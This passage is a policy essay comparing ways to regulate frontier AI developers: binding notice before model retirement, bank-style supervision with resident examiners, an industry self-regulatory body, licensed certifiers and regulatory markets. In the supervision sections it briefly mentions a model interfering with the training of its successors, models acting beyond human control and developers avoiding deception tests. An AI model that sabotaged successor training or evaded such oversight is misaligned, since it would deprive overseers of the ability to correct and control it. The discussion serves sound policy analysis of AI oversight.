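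| GPT-4.1 | GitHub Copilot | 7 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's interface | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's interface | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's interface | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

An insurer that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to sort claims, by training it further on the insurer's own examples, will lose its version when OpenAI shuts down the original. To switch to GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, the insurer must run old claims through the new model, compare the results and rewrite its instructions. It cannot count on fine-tuning a replacement, because OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform on 6 January, eight days before the shutdown. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a common programming interface, which would make it easier to connect to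 another developer's model, but that model would still give different answers.

A binding six-month notice rule would keep GPT-4.1 available until 14 April 2027, and a regulator could enforce it by comparing two dates. The rule would have to cover intermediaries such as GitHub, which dropped GPT-4.1 from its coding assistant while OpenAI was still selling it. It would also have to set a specific notice period. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning and then restored it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work. Willison recorded a promise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give "plenty of notice" in future, but the next notice was 15 days. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers seven more weeks to use the model in customised versions of ChatGPT. An equal-access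 rule might allow that difference, but OpenAI would have to justify it.

The cost to a developer is uncertain. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says the cost and complexity of keeping models available are roughly proportional to the number served, but it gives no dollar figure. Anthropic removed eight Claude models from its own interface in 2026, most after about 60 days' notice. If it had sent the same notices but waited at least six months each time, it would have been running about two more models at any moment, compared with the 18 it runs now. That suggests the costs that depend on the number of models would have been roughly a tenth higher, though a little-used model probably costs less than a popular one.

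A developer could avoid much of this cost by announcing retirements earlier. Anthropic already publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, usually a year after launch. The developer would mainly lose flexibility, because it would have to decide months ahead how to use its computers.

A continuity duty would be more demanding. In its strict form, it would bar a developer from retiring a model while customers still depended on it, unless a regulator agreed. An electricity company can replace a power station without its customers noticing, but a replacement model behaves differently, so the developer would have to keep the old one. Old models would accumulate and take up capacity, and Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. The duty could also keep faulty models in use. OpenAI has admitted, for example, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to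 recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The duty would therefore need a safety exception, and checking whether a developer's safety reason was genuine takes far more judgment than comparing dates.

A milder version would let customers pay for continued access. OpenAI already sometimes offers dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A regulator could require developers to make such offers on equal terms. Customers who needed the old model would pay most of the cost, and small ones might not be able to afford it.

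### Competition, falling prices and protected monopolies

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that AI is not a natural monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI compete at the frontier, they write, and other companies offer models about as good as the best were six months earlier, at much lower cost. They add that the initial expense does not shut rivals out if about $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs can bring in over $10 billion of revenue. User data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise calls fears of monopoly through data overstated, and warns that early antitrust intervention could harm competition.

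This answers Narechania's 2022 argument about models well. It is weaker against the argument about cloud computing, because open models still need somewhere to run, and Goldstein and Salib themselves think the chip and cloud markets look substantially more concentrated than the model market. Competition also does not remove the need for notice. Even if the insurer could choose among several developers, it would still have to rebuild its system. Common law required innkeepers to accept travellers even when other inns were nearby.

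Customers could instead negotiate notice periods in their contracts, and in a competitive market some developers might offer longer ones to attract business. Large customers can probably negotiate such terms, but small ones have to rely on the developer's published policy, and the GPT-4.1 case suggests that a policy gives little protection when there is no penalty for breaking it.

Falling prices are a stronger objection to price control. Goldstein and Salib point out that o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, while its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Narechania and Sitaraman reply to such arguments that a company may sell below cost to drive out rivals and raise its prices later. The developers' losses are consistent with that strategy, but Goldstein and Salib attribute them mainly to spending on research and growth. The case for having a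 commission set prices is weak until prices rise or rivals leave.

Utility status could also protect a monopoly, as it does for local electricity networks. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for AI, because even the leading experts disagree about which technical approach will work, and the way to find out is to let many companies try. They also quote a textbook's warning that regulation often remains after the natural monopoly has disappeared. Its example is the railways, which lost much of their cost advantage to trucks from the 1920s.

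Narechania and Sitaraman, however, intend their access and separation rules to let more companies in, and they do not propose giving any developer an exclusive licence. Goldstein and Salib accept that measures to increase competition fit their analysis better than managed monopoly does. The duties can also be adopted separately. In an article on large technology companies, McNish (2026) proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a service as a natural monopoly, and uses it to distinguish the roles of remedies such as equal access and shared governance. A legislature could require six months' notice without controlling prices or limiting entry. Even that rule might be harder on a small developer, which has fewer computers to spare for old models.

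## The case for bank-style supervision of AI companies

Requiring developers to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model would help an insurer that depends on it, but it wouldn't show the government whether the replacement could help someone attack a hospital's computers. Several writers think bank-style supervision would provide that information. They agree with the critics that frontier developers change what they do very often, but see this as a reason for supervision. Large banks are also complicated and change often, and they think this is why governments watch banks continuously instead of approving their products one at a time.

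### The Wharton proposal

Peter Conti-Brown and Kevin Werbach (2026), two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued in the Wall Street Journal on 18 May that bank supervision is the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs. They wrote that banks are too complex for legislators to govern by rules alone and "too dynamic for one-time approval". Banks give examiners information that the banks could never safely publish, and the professors wanted a similar channel for AI. Fees from the industry could fund the new supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

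*Experts Everywhere*, a blog post that quotes and rejects the article, replies that examiners did not prevent the bank failures of 2023, that officials leak confidential data, and that the US government is bad at keeping Chinese spies out. The worries about leaks and spying apply even more to AI developers, because their secrets could do more damage than most banks' if leaked or stolen.

By August, Conti-Brown was also recommending stress tests, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026). A bank's stress test estimates how much money it would lose in a hypothetical crisis, which can then be compared with its capital. An AI developer could rehearse the theft of a model or the failure of a safeguard, but the result would be a subjective judgment of how well it coped.

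The industries differ more deeply in what governments have promised. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Conti-Brown and the historian Sean Vanatta, describes supervision as an unequal sharing of risk. Bankers manage the everyday risks, and the government keeps control of the risk that remains, because it has in effect guaranteed that the financial system will survive. No government has made such a promise about an AI company. The public would still bear much of the cost of a catastrophe, so the reasoning applies to the worst risks, but it gives little support for supervising ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

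### Access and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills treats access to information and discretion to act as the two elements of supervision. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. Depending on what they learn, they might give informal advice, require a change in the company's practices, delay a product or begin formal enforcement. Without both elements, officials would either be unable to stop a disaster they saw developing or have to act on guesses.

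Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also learn of abilities that a developer had discovered but not announced, and stagger releases so that institutions critical to safety had time to prepare.

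Supervisors can ask about a new danger as soon as they hear of it, without waiting for a rule that describes it. Bank examiners, for example, began asking about AI under their existing powers. Wills sees supervision as a way to build expertise now and delay strict rules until there is better evidence for them. This flexibility creates uncertainty for companies, which cannot always tell what will satisfy the supervisor.

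The lack of an agreed measure of AI safety is less of an obstacle to supervision than to a fixed standard. Congress has never specified how safe banks should be, as the former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), and the agencies have no guiding principle of their own, yet bank supervision has lasted for generations. But bank examiners do have capital ratios, and nuclear inspectors have estimates of how often a reactor core would suffer damage. An AI examiner would have to rely more on questions about conduct, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone acted on the results. Those questions can be answered, but a developer could do all of this properly and still release a dangerous model.

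Tarullo's observation also supports the complaint that, when nobody has set a target, it is hard to show that a supervisor is too strict or too lax, and two companies with the same fault may be treated differently. Wills concedes that such wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law. His article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where it could work, where no other kind of regulation would, and where the goal matters enough to justify the risk of giving officials so much freedom. He concludes that frontier AI is such a case. His claim that nothing else would work is the hardest to accept, because governments have barely tried the alternatives on frontier developers.

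### Examiners who stay

Supervisors may visit a company once a year or follow it every day. The most intensive form is sometimes called dedicated continuous supervision. The supervisor receives information continuously, and a fixed group of officials works on one company until they know its systems, habits and people. The usual model is the Federal Reserve, which has a team of 15 to 20 examiners for each of the eight largest banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants. On-site offices matter less in banking, where examiners can do nearly everything remotely, and British bank supervisors tend not to have them. AI is probably closer to banking in this respect.

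The first layer of monitoring is software that can scan automatic data feeds for odd patterns, if the data are in a standard form. The next layer is the regular reports, meetings and in-depth examinations that large banks already undergo. At an AI developer, the feed might include the company's own misuse alerts, and an in-depth examination might repeat a safety test whose result looked too good. Examiners could also ask for records of a model's reasoning, logs of its answers with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model not trained to refuse requests. Most of the time, though, they would check how the company manages risk, and they would test a model themselves mainly when they doubted what they had been told.

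All this is expensive, and only finance and nuclear power have the full version. This seems to be because companies in these industries gain a lot by gaming predictable reports, outsiders struggle to understand how they operate, and trouble can develop between scheduled inspections. An accident would also cost society far more than the examiners do, and there are few enough companies or plants for each to have its own team.

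Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. Estimates of the number of American frontier companies range from about three to ten. The speed condition may matter most. Developers concentrate their safety tests around a model's release, but a company may be using its strongest model for its own research before then. During that time the model could interfere with the training of its successors, or a thief could copy it, and an inspector who arrived for the release would be too late to prevent either. It is less clear that AI companies are unusually prone to gaming the rules, although they have a lot of money at stake.

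The comparison is loose, however. Nuclear accidents frighten the public, and politics may explain the intensity of nuclear inspection better than any list of conditions. Dedicated teams may also be slower to adapt than their supporters assume. In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, divides supervisors into hedgehogs, who know one thing very well, and foxes, who learn quickly. He wants to replace fixed teams of specialists with a mixture of the two. An examiner who has spent years on one developer's defences against biological misuse may not notice that the danger has moved elsewhere.

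Examiners also cannot see everything. Financial firms ban staff from discussing work on personal email so that supervisors can read the messages later, but two people can still talk in a corridor. Even a team of 20 examiners has to rely on the company to select and summarise its records. The company has some reason to be honest, since an examiner who suspects concealment will dig deeper and take up more of its time. Other kinds of regulation have the same problem and give regulators less access, so examiners' limited view is a weak argument for choosing one of them instead.

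### When examiners go easy

Close contact does worsen the problem of capture, a regulator's drift toward serving the companies it oversees. In supervision, capture usually takes the form of leniency. An examiner who hopes for a much better-paid job at the company has a motive to overlook things. Another may want nothing from the company but come to admire its staff and share their assumptions after spending every day among them. Examiners can easily be lenient because they have discretion, and outsiders have trouble noticing because supervision is confidential.

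Regulators have several remedies. They can move examiners to a different company at least every five years, do more work away from the company's offices, and make examiners wait several years before working for a company they supervised. They can run more horizontal examinations across several companies and invite outside reviewers to check the results. They can also appoint someone to argue against the examination team's conclusions.

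Another remedy is to have several agencies supervise each company, because the company would then need to win over all of them. The United States divides bank supervision this way, though not everybody wanted it to. According to American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under Franklin Roosevelt, would continue to serve only if the president supported an overhaul that put the Fed alone in charge.

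These remedies have drawbacks. Rotation loses the knowledge of a company that a dedicated team is meant to build. A waiting period deters recruits, especially in a field where a few companies offer many of the best jobs. Horizontal examinations seem to offer the best trade-off for AI. If examiners ask five developers how they would detect the theft of a model, a weak answer will stand out, and examiners who have grown too fond of one company will have to explain why they accepted it.

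### Regulating the company instead of the model

Wills's legal trigger depends on the computing power used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such triggers go out of date. They prefer entity-based regulation, in which a feature of the company, such as its research spending, triggers the rules. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

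Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which did better than its predecessors largely because it spent time reasoning before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The threshold rested on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mostly on the computing power used in training. It would also have become too broad, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models eventually pass any fixed figure. Legislators tried to limit that problem by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

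Counting the operations is difficult. Developers now train models partly on data that other models have produced, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used to produce those data. It would also have to decide whether to count a failed training run that the developer restarts halfway. If a developer uses a very large model to find a way to train its successor with less computing, the successor may fall below the threshold although it is more capable. States could answer these questions differently, so a law in California might cover a model that a similar law in New York does not.

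A legislature could instead base the trigger on a model's dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that there is no agreed way yet to measure these abilities, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them. For example, a company that never tested its model for deception could truthfully say it had found none.

Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators find them easier to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies. Once a pharmaceutical company has shipped a drug, it can do little to make those pills more dangerous, so it makes sense for the law to focus on the drug. At a bank, a failure elsewhere in the business can make a safe product risky overnight.

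Some of the risks cited in the case for bank-style supervision do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. The danger would come from using them together, and a test of either model alone could miss it.

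Entity-based rules can also avoid some arguments about what counts as a new model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a developer might report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever it called the product. The developer would still usually be the first to decide what counts as "substantial", but an examiner with access to its records could at least challenge that decision.

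Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would include a developer that trained many small models or kept its best model for internal use, but not start-ups. A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and such attempts would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

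The trigger would miss developers that spend less and whose models trail the best by a few months. If such models became capable enough to help with biological weapons, a rule aimed at the biggest spenders would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. The definition also requires a general-purpose aim, so a billion-dollar project to build a specialised biology model would probably fall outside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would leave such systems to other rules.

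### A year at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has produced an unusually detailed plan for supervising AI companies much as banks are supervised. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from August 2026, is a blueprint for a federal law. A companion piece, *The Frontier Scenario*, describes an imagined year under that law at a fictional company, Unicorn AI. The story supplies the staffing numbers and most of the testing deadlines, which the blueprint leaves open. It makes the plan much easier to picture, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence that real examiners would perform as well.

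The blueprint covers a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unicorn qualifies when it plans a training run about four times the computing threshold, and it can determine this without an official. But because both conditions must hold, a company that spent billions on smaller models would not be covered, and the counting problems would return. ARI accepts that computing power is an imperfect proxy. It wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

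Within 60 days, Unicorn files a safety framework that describes the risks Unicorn tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and models that act beyond human control. The government publishes it after checking that it meets minimum federal standards. Examiners then assess separately whether Unicorn follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough. Under the blueprint, a private body may never decide whether the framework is good enough.

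A team of 10 to 12 examiners is based at the company. They can read internal test results, reports by staff who try to break the company's models, and records of who raised a concern with whom. They do not approve research or sit in on product decisions, so they have less power than the supervisors Wills describes. But they are familiar with the company's work, so when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the lead examiner knows enough to ask why.

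Unicorn is the twelfth company in the regime. If each had a team of this size, the government would need 120 to 144 resident examiners, close to the number the Federal Reserve assigns to the eight largest banks. That total is manageable, but these people could earn far more at the companies they examine. Wills suggests that agencies can offer public service and real decisions to make, which will attract some good candidates but probably not enough. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special authority over hiring and pay, perhaps through a national laboratory. Industry fees could cover the cost, but they would not by themselves lift a government salary cap. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes avoiding the cap through an industry-funded body that could pay market wages.

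Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it first uses its new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory, who are separate from the resident team, then have 30 days to test the model, and can get more time only by giving a reason in writing. They test a version without safeguards so that trained refusals don't hide what the model can do. If they find no problems, Unicorn can start using the model internally, but the model must be evaluated again before public release.

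Visiting examiners would be an attractive target for spies. In the story, they work in an isolated testing environment under government control, and Unicorn supplies the computing power and access to the model. A stricter rule would keep any work that needs the weights at the developer's offices, so that no copy leaves the building. Even then, the examiners' notes would need protection, because a list of ways around a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker who can reach the model through its public interface.

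In Unicorn's evaluation, the specialists get further with cyberattacks than the company's own testers had, and conclude that the model has crossed a threshold that Unicorn had judged it to be just below. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, much like a bank examiner's "matter requiring attention", and Unicorn has seven days to answer with a plan. Unicorn repeats its tests with a more thorough method and adds safeguards. It stops using the model internally in the meantime because its own framework requires it.

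This is a large part of ARI's answer to the charge of arbitrary power, since the company wrote the rule before anyone applied it. For unforeseen dangers that no rule covers, named senior officials could halt a project or recall a model, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI contrasts this with August 2026, when, by its account, the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria.

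The protection is weaker in ordinary disputes. Under the blueprint, work would stop until the two sides resolve any disagreement about whether a safeguard is adequate, with no deadline. A stubborn examiner could hold up a model for much longer than 72 hours without going to court.

At Unicorn, the disagreement lasts a few weeks and the public never hears of it. Confidentiality probably makes the company more candid, but it would also have hidden a decision to leniently approve the model. The blueprint includes some outside checks. Developers must publish test results when they release a model to the public, whistleblowers have legal protection, and the Government Accountability Office reviews the regime before it expires after nine years. A whistleblower might expose a particular case of leniency, but the other checks would tend to be too slow or too general to do so.

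Unicorn also reports every quarter on how far it has automated its own research, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of automated output that a person reviews. The resident examiners make their own estimates, and a large gap between the two is a warning. Late in the year, a new system of AI agents takes over much of the company's testing, the automated share in that area rises by more than 40 percent, and human review falls. Unicorn has four business days to report the change. The examiners already expected roughly this change, but they now have figures to verify.

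Most of these duties follow the company. The ones most likely to delay a release follow the model.

| Step | Timing at Unicorn AI | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by the law | When the company passes both thresholds | Model (computing power) and company (spending) |
| Safety framework | Within 60 days of coverage; within 60 days of new federal standards | Company |
| Resident examiners | Permanent | Company |
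| Notice and government evaluation | Notice 45 days before internal use; 30 days of testing | Model |
| Reply to a findings letter | Seven days | Model, in this case |
| Reports on automated research | Quarterly | Company |
| Report of a material change in automation | Four business days | Company |

The difference matters for updates that arrive without a new model. When OpenAI accidentally cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems, a resident examiner with access to the company's records might have found the fault before the 25 days were up. The notice and evaluation at Unicorn would not have applied, because they cover only a "new frontier model". ARI expects significant further training to need examination too, but it does not define how much change makes a model new. A developer could describe a major retraining as a routine update and wait for the examiners to object. A cautious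 regulator could instead treat every adjustment as a new model, which would bring back prior approval for a product that changes every few weeks.

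## The case for industry bodies and licensed verifiers that can change rules quickly

Any definition of how much further training makes a model new will probably need revising soon, because developers keep improving models in ways that rule-makers did not foresee. If the definition is in a statute, Congress may take years to change it. Some writers therefore see slow rule-making as the main weakness of the older regimes. They would have legislators set broad goals and let private bodies write the detailed rules under government oversight.

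Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. An SRO is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency. The one Thomas proposes would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. He points out that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and that officials lack the developers' inside knowledge. He also thinks competition discourages caution, because a company that tests for longer releases its models later and may lose customers. Rules that bind every developer would remove that disadvantage.

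### How FINRA changes its rules

Thomas takes as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American firms that trade securities for customers. FINRA is private, but every such firm must belong to it, and the industry's fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. It writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

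A minor or uncontroversial change to a FINRA rule takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time. A major rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

Part of the electricity industry has a similar arrangement. State commissions approve local prices through rate cases, but an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is responsible for the grid's reliability standards, overseen by a federal agency. AI regulation could therefore borrow from utility regulation without adopting the rate case.

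### Thomas's design for AI

In July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) set out a detailed plan for an industry body that Congress would require every frontier developer to join. At first, this would include any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold with the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan described. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Members would not make these changes because they could set the boundary to their own advantage. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules but would have no vote.

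In April Thomas wanted developers to pay fees. By July he preferred to charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The body would then depend less on any one developer. It could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas thinks Congress would never allow for civil servants.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Only the board could remove its members.

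This protection matters more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter allowed the president to dismiss the heads of almost any federal agency at will. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Federal Reserve is the only exception. The president could not dismiss the board of a private body. But the agency above it would still approve its rules and budget, so a determined president could put pressure on the board through the agency.

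An industry body that can change its rules quickly may still choose not to. Thomas admits that, without outside pressure, the members' best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would let the agency demand a proposal by a deadline and impose its own rule if the proposal was inadequate. The SEC can already rewrite a self-regulatory organization's rules, though it rarely does. The federal agency that oversees the electricity body can order a proposal but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor.

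Enforcement would resemble bank supervision. Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would check how each developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. Thomas expects developers to support this because each wants its rivals examined. But they might also prefer to agree quietly to be lenient with one another, which is one reason he would let the agency enforce the rules directly.

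### Changing one safety test

Suppose the AI body requires developers to ask each new model 300 questions about dangerous viruses. A high score leads to further tests. After a few months, every leading model answers nearly all the questions correctly, so the scores no longer help the body decide which models need further tests.

The staff could write harder questions for a benchmark. Thomas counts an updated benchmark as a minor change, so the new questions would apply the day the body published them. If it published them on 1 March and copied FINRA's 60-day period, comments would close on 30 April, and the agency could suspend the change until then. A developer releasing a model in late March would have to use the new questions.

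The staff might instead want to replace the questions with an experiment. Volunteers without training in biology would try to plan a laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some without. This is a new kind of test, so it would take the slower route. The body would publish a proposal on 1 March, collect comments and wait for the agency's approval. If that took four months, the experiment would become compulsory around 1 July. At its average pace in 2026, Anthropic would have made about five launches under the old test in the meantime.

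The two routes make sense as long as everyone agrees which changes are minor. Raising the score that triggers further tests from 80 to 90 percent would change only one number, but it could exempt a dangerous model from those tests. Members would have a reason to call it a technical adjustment. A statute could reserve the fast route for changes that make a test stricter, although people will sometimes disagree about which changes do.

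Public comment would also work less well than in finance, where FINRA can publish the whole text of a rule about record-keeping. The AI body could not safely publish its test questions about viruses, because developers could train their models on them and some of the questions might help an attacker. Outsiders would have to comment on a description of the test.

Changing rules quickly also raises a legal difficulty. In July, Thomas wrote that under the Constitution a private body's rules cannot take effect without government approval, so the agency must approve every new rule. This is hard to reconcile with his April plan to let minor changes take effect at once. The agency might solve this by approving a general rule in advance that lets the staff update the questions, but it would have to decide at the start how much freedom to give them.

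### Certifiers that developers choose

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, wants several private bodies to compete. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license these bodies. Developers could choose a body or stay out of the scheme. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year.

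A certified developer would be protected from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over injury or loss, when someone else misused its model. If a criminal used the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer only for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also suggests a weaker version that would cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage.

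These bodies could change their rules faster than Thomas's SRO, because the commission would judge each body's work without approving every rule. Companies that release a dozen models a year may need more frequent checks than a yearly audit, and Ball expects the bodies to use AI agents for automated monitoring between audits. He would also have them oversee the whole company, partly because developers make small changes to their models' weights almost every week.

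Developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer with that body loses its protection, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid a careless certifier. Thomas replies that Ball also wants specialised bodies for small parts of the industry, and that a body with few members would create little peer pressure. With only about a dozen frontier developers, even the general bodies would be small. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose a third of the industry to lawsuits at once.

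### Testers that developers must hire

Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes regulatory markets, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcome and license several private companies to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them and pass its tests.

For example, the government might require that a model give a terrorist group no more help in developing a biological weapon than existing tools do. One testing company might have experts question the model for weeks, while another might run experiments with volunteers. Either could change its method at any time if it still met the goal. The goal would still apply when a new model arrived, which makes this the neatest of the three answers to rapid change.

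A government may not be able to tell whether a testing company has met its goal. For self-driving cars, Hadfield suggests a goal of fewer accidents than human drivers, which a government can check by counting accidents. It cannot judge a biological-weapons test this way, because there are no past AI-assisted attacks to count and everyone hopes there never will be. Thomas argues that officials would have to develop and run their own tests to check the private ones, duplicating the work. Hadfield accepts that her scheme depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the testing companies. She thinks this is easier than regulating developers directly, because there would be fewer testing companies than developers and the government could demand whatever data it needed as a condition of the licence.

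| | Thomas's SRO | Ball's certifiers | Hadfield's regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sets the goal? | Congress sets the scope; the SRO writes the rules and an agency approves them | Each private body, within the aim of preventing injury and loss | The government |
| Who tests? | The SRO's staff, or outside auditors under its rules | The body the developer chose | The licensed company the developer hired |
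| Who pays? | Developers (April version) or suppliers of computing power (July version) | Private funders, and probably developers through fees | Developers, possibly with help from investors or charities |
| What stops a race to the easiest verifier? | There is only one SRO | A body's developers all lose their protection if it loses its licence | A lenient company can lose its licence and all its customers |

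Testers have a conflict of interest when the developers they test both choose and pay them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using only non-industry money to write the safety standards and spending the industry's money on shared testing tools. The risk may be greater for AI because there are few customers. A testing company with three clients would lose a large part of its income if one left.

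California has adopted a limited version of licensed verification. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade group objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

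Gadinis, a law professor, asks what standard these auditors would check against, and wants an independent board to write one, as boards do for company accounts. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee that the profession controlled. In 2001 it became an independent board, with full-time members who had given up their jobs at accounting firms. This example is encouraging on independence but not on speed, since the change took 28 years. It came after the SEC had refused to recognise the committee's rules without reform.

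### Whether faster rules solve the pacing problem

Thomas claims his rule-making process "solves the pacing problem". It would probably be much faster than Congress or the courts, but a government agency could also be fast. In July Thomas conceded that Congress could let an agency charge fees, pay high salaries, skip the usual comment periods and put industry experts on its committees. He prefers an SRO because Congress has repeatedly given SROs these advantages and has never given them all to a direct regulator. That record is a reasonable basis for predicting what Congress will do, but it is weak evidence that private rule-makers are better.

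The power to act quickly also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Bank regulators could have replaced their guidance on model risk without an act of Congress, but they kept it for 15 years.

The bigger problem is that requiring a test does not make it valid. If FINRA requires brokers to keep certain records, an inspector can look for them. The AI body could make its virus questions compulsory in a day, but it might need years to learn whether a high score predicts real danger. Frontier testing has no settled science, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and testers often do not report how uncertain their results are. As Hadfield notes, drug companies know which risks to look for and how to analyse a trial, but attempts to provoke AI models into dangerous behaviour are largely improvised. Revising the tests often could make matters worse, because models given different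 tests are hard to compare.

Thomas's SRO could help improve the tests. It could bring together safety staff from rival developers, who might otherwise risk breaking antitrust law by cooperating, and it could afford good researchers. Hadfield's scheme addresses the problem more directly, since a company that invented a better or cheaper test could make money from it, which she hopes would attract investors. Investors may find the market too small, with only a dozen frontier developers to sell to, although some tests could also be useful to the many businesses that use AI.

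Thomas thinks the small number of developers mostly helps his plan, because an agency can watch a dozen companies closely, whereas the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But it also makes punishment harder. If FINRA bars a small broker, its customers can easily find another. Suspending a leading AI model could disrupt thousands of businesses and weaken the government's own cyber defences, so developers might doubt the body would do it. With so few developers, the body would also see far fewer ordinary failures to learn from.

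One of Thomas's safeguards may not work in an industry of a dozen developers. He wants developers to elect the industry's board members, so that no company has a guaranteed seat. But if the AI board had 10 industry seats, as FINRA's does, nearly every developer could have one anyway. He would allow each founding company its own seat at first and start elections once membership passed a certain number, which the industry might never reach.

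### What has happened to the US plan

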